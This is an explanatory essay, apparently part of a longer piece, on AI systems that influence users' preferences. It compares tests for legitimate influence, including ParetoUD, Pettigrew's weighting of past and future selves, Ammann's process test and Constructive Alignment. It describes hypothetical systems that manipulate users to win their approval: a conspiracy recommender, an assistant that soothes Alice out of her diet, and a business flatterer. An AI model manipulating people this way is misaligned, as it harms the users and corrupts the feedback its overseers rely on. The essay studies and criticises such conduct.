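The recommender that shows Bob conspiracy theories and the trainer that nudges Diana off the couch have the same mathematical model, so anyone who discards Bob's approval because the system caused it must discard Diana's too. Carroll and colleagues extend this argument to objectives in general. If a system starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's, and it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, then any general formula that uses only scores and transitions will be wrong about one of them.

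One objection to the argument is that the model leaves out important facts, namely that Bob's new beliefs are false and Diana's exercise is good for her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but doubt that developers could elicit everything relevant from people and express it in scores. Another objection is that the trainer should not nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues are unsure about this themselves. They mark leaving Bob alone as desirable, but put a question mark next to nudging Diana. Someone who would leave both alone can reject the argument, but would also have to object to many tutors and therapists.

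A developer can write a suitable objective by hand for a case as simple as Bob's. But a social media feed influences its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, so its developer needs a test that works for cases nobody has listed.

### Agreement beforehand

If people agree to an influence before it begins, their later approval seems to be their own, because the influence can't yet have distorted their judgement and people normally have authority over their own future. This test protects Bob, who would refuse the conspiracy content, and upholds the request Alice made in January.

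The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a difficulty, because people can't always assess an experience before they have it. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her two definitions. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. A personally transformative experience substantially revises her core preferences or her sense of being herself. Falling in love for the first time, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, can do both. Similarly, a pupil who has never enjoyed a poem can't yet assess the poetry lessons she refuses.

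A person can agree to a process without knowing how it will change her. Someone may suspect he is missing something in jazz and decide to listen to it for a few weeks. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons that rest on such a partial grasp of a value *proleptic*. But agreeing to a term of lessons doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the teacher might do, so the test needs a standard for how the teacher may proceed.

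It also has to specify when to ask. Diana refuses the nudge on the couch, but she might have agreed to it that morning.

### Approval afterwards

Governments face a similar problem when they "nudge" citizens, for example by having a cafeteria put fruit where people see it first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment. People usually know more about their own lives than officials do, and they know more about a choice once they have lived with it.

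In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) discusses a case where this test fails. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, they may later judge the nudge legitimate only because their values have changed. Influenced Bob passes the test in this way. The final-reward objective has the same fault because it scores every step by the person's last cognitive state.

Sometimes the test doesn't favor one option over another. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that people who face a life-changing decision might be happy whichever way it goes. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the child they have. They would presumably have felt the same about a different child. Their approval is sincere, but it is weak evidence that they chose well, because another choice would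 have led to it too.

Paul and Sunstein suggest that another measure of welfare might settle such cases, though they raise serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his remedy, Pettigrew would require that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. He applies this requirement only to a person's *global* utilities. *Local* utilities express what she values at one moment, while global utilities also give weight to what she values at other times.

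The distinction could help Diana. On the couch she dislikes the nudge, but if she gives enough weight to how she will feel tomorrow, her global judgement may favour it. Natural Bob would probably still refuse. But an assistant would have trouble applying the distinction, because a thumbs-down from the couch looks the same whether Diana is reporting a passing mood or a considered view.

### What people want to want

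A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to such *higher-order preferences* in 1971. If people identify more closely with the preferences they want to have than with their passing urges, an influence that changes those urges to match is a form of help. In January Alice likes burgers but wishes she didn't, so encouragement helps her in this sense, whereas soothing works against her wish.

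In a dynamic reward MDP, a person can express such a wish only indirectly, through her scores for what the system does. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one cognitive state to another. One way to write this is

$$R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_{t+1}$ is the state in which the action leaves her. January Alice could then deduct 50 points whenever soothing lowers her standards, and deduct nothing when accurate information about her health does the same.

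But *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* points out that the selves before and after a choice may also differ in their higher-order preferences. By April, Alice may be glad to have become someone who doesn't fuss about food. January Alice and April Alice then disagree both about burgers and about what kind of person to be, and appealing to preferences about those preferences only repeats the problem.

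A defender of the test could reply that deeper preferences change more slowly. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and cites research finding that the values are relatively persistent. This makes them a steadier reference over three months, but helps less over ten years. Asking people about them is also risky, since participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment defended preferences that the experimenter had falsely attributed to them.

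### How the change came about

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, focuses on how a preference changes instead of the resulting preference. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that values are malleable and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in them nor prevent legitimate ones. She proposes judging legitimacy by self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

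Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively until he enjoys them. A woman acquires the same taste in a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Because the taste is the same, the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it, and nobody has to decide whether loving jazz is good. A third person becomes obsessed with jazz after watching videos that a recommender keeps suggesting. This person never set out to change, but nobody coerced them either. Ammann finds elements of both legitimate and illegitimate change in this case.

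Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how preferences can change without a manipulator, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences that adjust to what is available *adaptive*, and contrasts them with preferences that people deliberately change. An assistant could produce adaptive preferences without persuading anyone. If it suggests only meals it can order easily, Alice may stop caring about other meals, and her high ratings would partly reflect her limited options. Unplanned adaptation can still be good for people, as when someone who can no longer run comes to love swimming.

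Ammann's test is weak in Alice's case because she could have switched her assistant off on any evening, but the soothing removed her reason to. Being free to stop protects people only if they can tell that something is going wrong. The test also fits children badly, because they rarely choose their schooling, and Ammann says her account needs further work on parenting and education. She offers the test as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. The test would also rule out some changes that people would later welcome, which she accepts in order to avoid worse outcomes.

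A practical advantage is that much of the process is observable. A developer can check whether an assistant stated its aim, made false claims or made itself hard to leave, without estimating what Alice would have wanted if she had never used it.

### Letting one self decide

A developer who is confident about which version of a person to trust can use the *privileged-reward* objective. It scores every step by one chosen cognitive state, $\theta^*$, whatever state the person is in:

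$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If the developer chooses natural Bob and energised Diana, this gives the results that the two stories seemed to call for, but the developer has supplied the answer by choosing them. No simple rule makes the choice either. Trusting the earlier self, for example, protects Bob but pushes Derek, the reluctant poet, into a life he dislikes.

The chosen self could also be an ideal one. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral judgements refer to the reactions of an ideal observer, who would know and vividly perceive everything. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, suggested that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn the reward function of such a self, because developers would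 have to correct every bias in people's feedback or put people into a state where they had none.

Developers may unintentionally favor one version of a person over others. When they pool labels from many people at many times, and the model can't tell the raters' cognitive states apart, the resulting reward function mixes the preferences from those states. Carroll and colleagues observe that training on this mixture amounts to favoring one fixed reward function, which may not match the preferences a person would have in any cognitive state.

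In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the different selves' utilities. Suppose an assistant could follow any of five policies for three months, and January Alice and April Alice each score the whole period.

| What the assistant does | January Alice | April Alice | Average with equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Teaches her a quick recipe | 16 | 13 | 14.5 |
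| Plans her weekly shopping | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Reminds her of her diet every day | 19 | 7 | 13 |
| Soothes her | 2 | 25 | 13.5 |

The reminders rank first if January Alice has priority, and soothing ranks first if April Alice does. The recipe ranks first if the two have equal weight, but soothing overtakes it if January Alice's weight falls below about 46 per cent.

Someone has to set the weights, and Alice may set them differently as she changes. Carroll and colleagues warn that reassessing the weights at each decision can produce inconsistent plans. For example, the assistant might begin with recipes and switch to soothing once Alice gave more weight to her newer self. Carroll and colleagues also question whether weights can be kept separate from scores, since natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the contentment of the conspiracy theorist he could become. Averaging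 also assumes that a point means the same to both selves.

### When every self must agree

ParetoUD avoids both weights and a chosen self, because every possible version of the person must rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. If $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$, this requirement, called *unambiguous desirability*, is

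$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state that some policy could bring about. The system then discards any qualifying policy that another one matches for every self and beats for at least one.

In the table, the recipe and the shopping plan both qualify because each self scores them above 10. April Alice rules out the reminders, and January Alice rules out the soothing. Doing nothing also qualifies, but both selves score the recipe higher, so the assistant discards doing nothing. Neither the recipe nor the shopping plan scores higher with both selves, so the assistant may choose either. Multiplying all of April Alice's scores by a thousand would not change these results, because the test doesn't compare one self's scores with the other's.

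Suppose April Alice has grown tired of cooking, and scores the recipe 9 and the shopping plan 8. That leaves only doing nothing. January Alice would gain six points from the recipe and April Alice would lose one, but a single objection rules out a policy, however small the loss or large the gain.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate permitted influence with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's present self and both possible future selves, the cook and the teacher, consider staying stuck the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. The choice between the careers is arbitrary under ParetoUD, so an assistant whose owner earned money from cookery schools could push everyone in Taylor's position towards cooking without breaking the rule.

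Requiring agreement does prevent one serious mistake. In another example from the paper, a person has two cognitive states, and the system can influence them or do nothing. Their scores are as follows.

| Person's cognitive state | System does nothing | System influences them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer the system to do nothing. But an objective that adds up the scores the person gives at each step favours influence, because the influenced self scores everything higher. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0, 20 and 25, a total of 45. ParetoUD rejects this plan because each self, if it scored all three steps, would score the plan lower than doing nothing.

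Its weakness is that it gives too many selves a veto, because $\Theta$ includes states that only manipulation could produce. Suppose a recommender could show Bob a short lesson on spotting hoaxes. Natural Bob would welcome it, but the conspiracy theorist he might have become would object, and that objection counts even if the system never creates him. Developers could exclude selves that only manipulation would produce, but they would first need a test for manipulation.

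### Governing influence instead of removing it

Several earlier proposals try to remove a system's incentive to influence people. *Constructive Alignment* argues that developers should govern how preferences form instead of trying to prevent influence. It argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so any assistant they use for long will affect what they want.

The paper also criticises ParetoUD for often recommending inaction. This criticism holds, as April Alice's dislike of cooking illustrates, but the paper's explanation for it is mistaken. Inaction always qualifies because it is always at least as good as itself. The paper says it qualifies because it leaves the reward unchanged, but people can change while a system does nothing.

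*Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. The last column of this table applies those constraints to the soothing of Alice.

| Constraint | What it requires | Does it stop the soothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | Probably not: the conflict fades as she stops minding |
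| Reflective endorsement | Little regret at the end of the period | No: April Alice is content |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to a baseline | Yes, if the limit is tight enough |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that shape preferences | Only if the soothing misinforms her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Open options when the system is unsure what she wants | Perhaps, if her new habits are hard to reverse |

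Bounded influence therefore does most of the work in Alice's case. Let $\pi_0$ be the baseline policy and $d$ a measure of distance between preferences. The gap at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The gap may not exceed a limit $\delta_{\max}$ at any step, and its sum over the whole period may not exceed a budget $B$. Suppose Alice's strictness about food would stay at 7 out of 10 with a purely factual assistant, but would average 6, 4 and 2 in the three months of soothing. The gaps are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. A budget of 5 therefore rules out the soothing, while a budget of 10 allows it if $\delta_{\max}$ is at least 5.

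Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. If an assistant had an even chance of moving Alice to 10 or to 4, her average would stay at 7 and the measured gap would be zero, even though she was certain to change by three points.

For education, the paper suggests using a human tutor as the baseline rather than a life without AI. An AI tutor could then cultivate a taste for poetry as far as a good teacher would. The paper also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing course is harmful. In the case of addiction, staying close to that baseline would mean leaving the person addicted.

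The constraints can also conflict. An accurate warning about Alice's blood pressure could correct her beliefs but sharpen the conflict between what she wants and what she values. *Constructive Alignment* doesn't specify the limits, the distance measure or how to identify the layers of preference, and it reports no experiments. It presents its five constraints as one possible set. Unlike removing every incentive to influence people, its approach leaves a tutor or therapist able to influence them, but it requires developers to decide which changes count as improvements.

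### A tutor, a therapist and a flatterer

Suppose a girl's parents enrol her with an AI tutor, which tells her openly that it hopes she will learn to enjoy poetry, and she does. A man asks an AI therapist to help him stop avoiding people, and each week it sets him a social task he dreads. A third system praises a user's business plans until he believes they rarely need criticism. All three people come to approve of the system that changed them.

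| Test | Tutor | Therapist | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement beforehand | Doubtful: she finds poems dull | Yes: he asked for help | No, if he knew what it would do |
| Approval afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What they want to want | Yes, if she would like to enjoy poems | Yes: he wants to stop avoiding people | No, if he wants to recognise his mistakes |
| Quality of the process | Mostly: the aim is open, but her parents chose the lessons | Yes, if he can stop when he likes | No: it relies on a false belief |
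| Agreement of every self | Only if she would rather have lessons than none, even in September | Not if he would refuse when most anxious | No |

The flatterer passes only the test of later approval, which is also the only test that ordinary approval training applies. Its user is confident because he holds a false belief about his plans, and a frank review by a bank might end that confidence. The pupil's taste is more robust because she can read poems the tutor never mentioned and find out whether she likes them.

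The therapist is the clearest case of help, but can still fail ParetoUD, the strictest test. If the man's anxious self judges the course of therapy only by how he feels on the morning of a task, ParetoUD rules out anything the therapist could do. If that self also counts the friends he hopes to make, he may approve of the whole course. The result depends on what the developer asks him and when.

In training too, the best time to collect a rating depends on the case. The man might rate a hard session 3 on the day and 9 at the end of the course. The later rating seems the better guide, because training on the first would teach the therapist to set easier tasks or none. With the business adviser, a later rating would come after weeks of praise, when the user is least able to see what is wrong with the praise.
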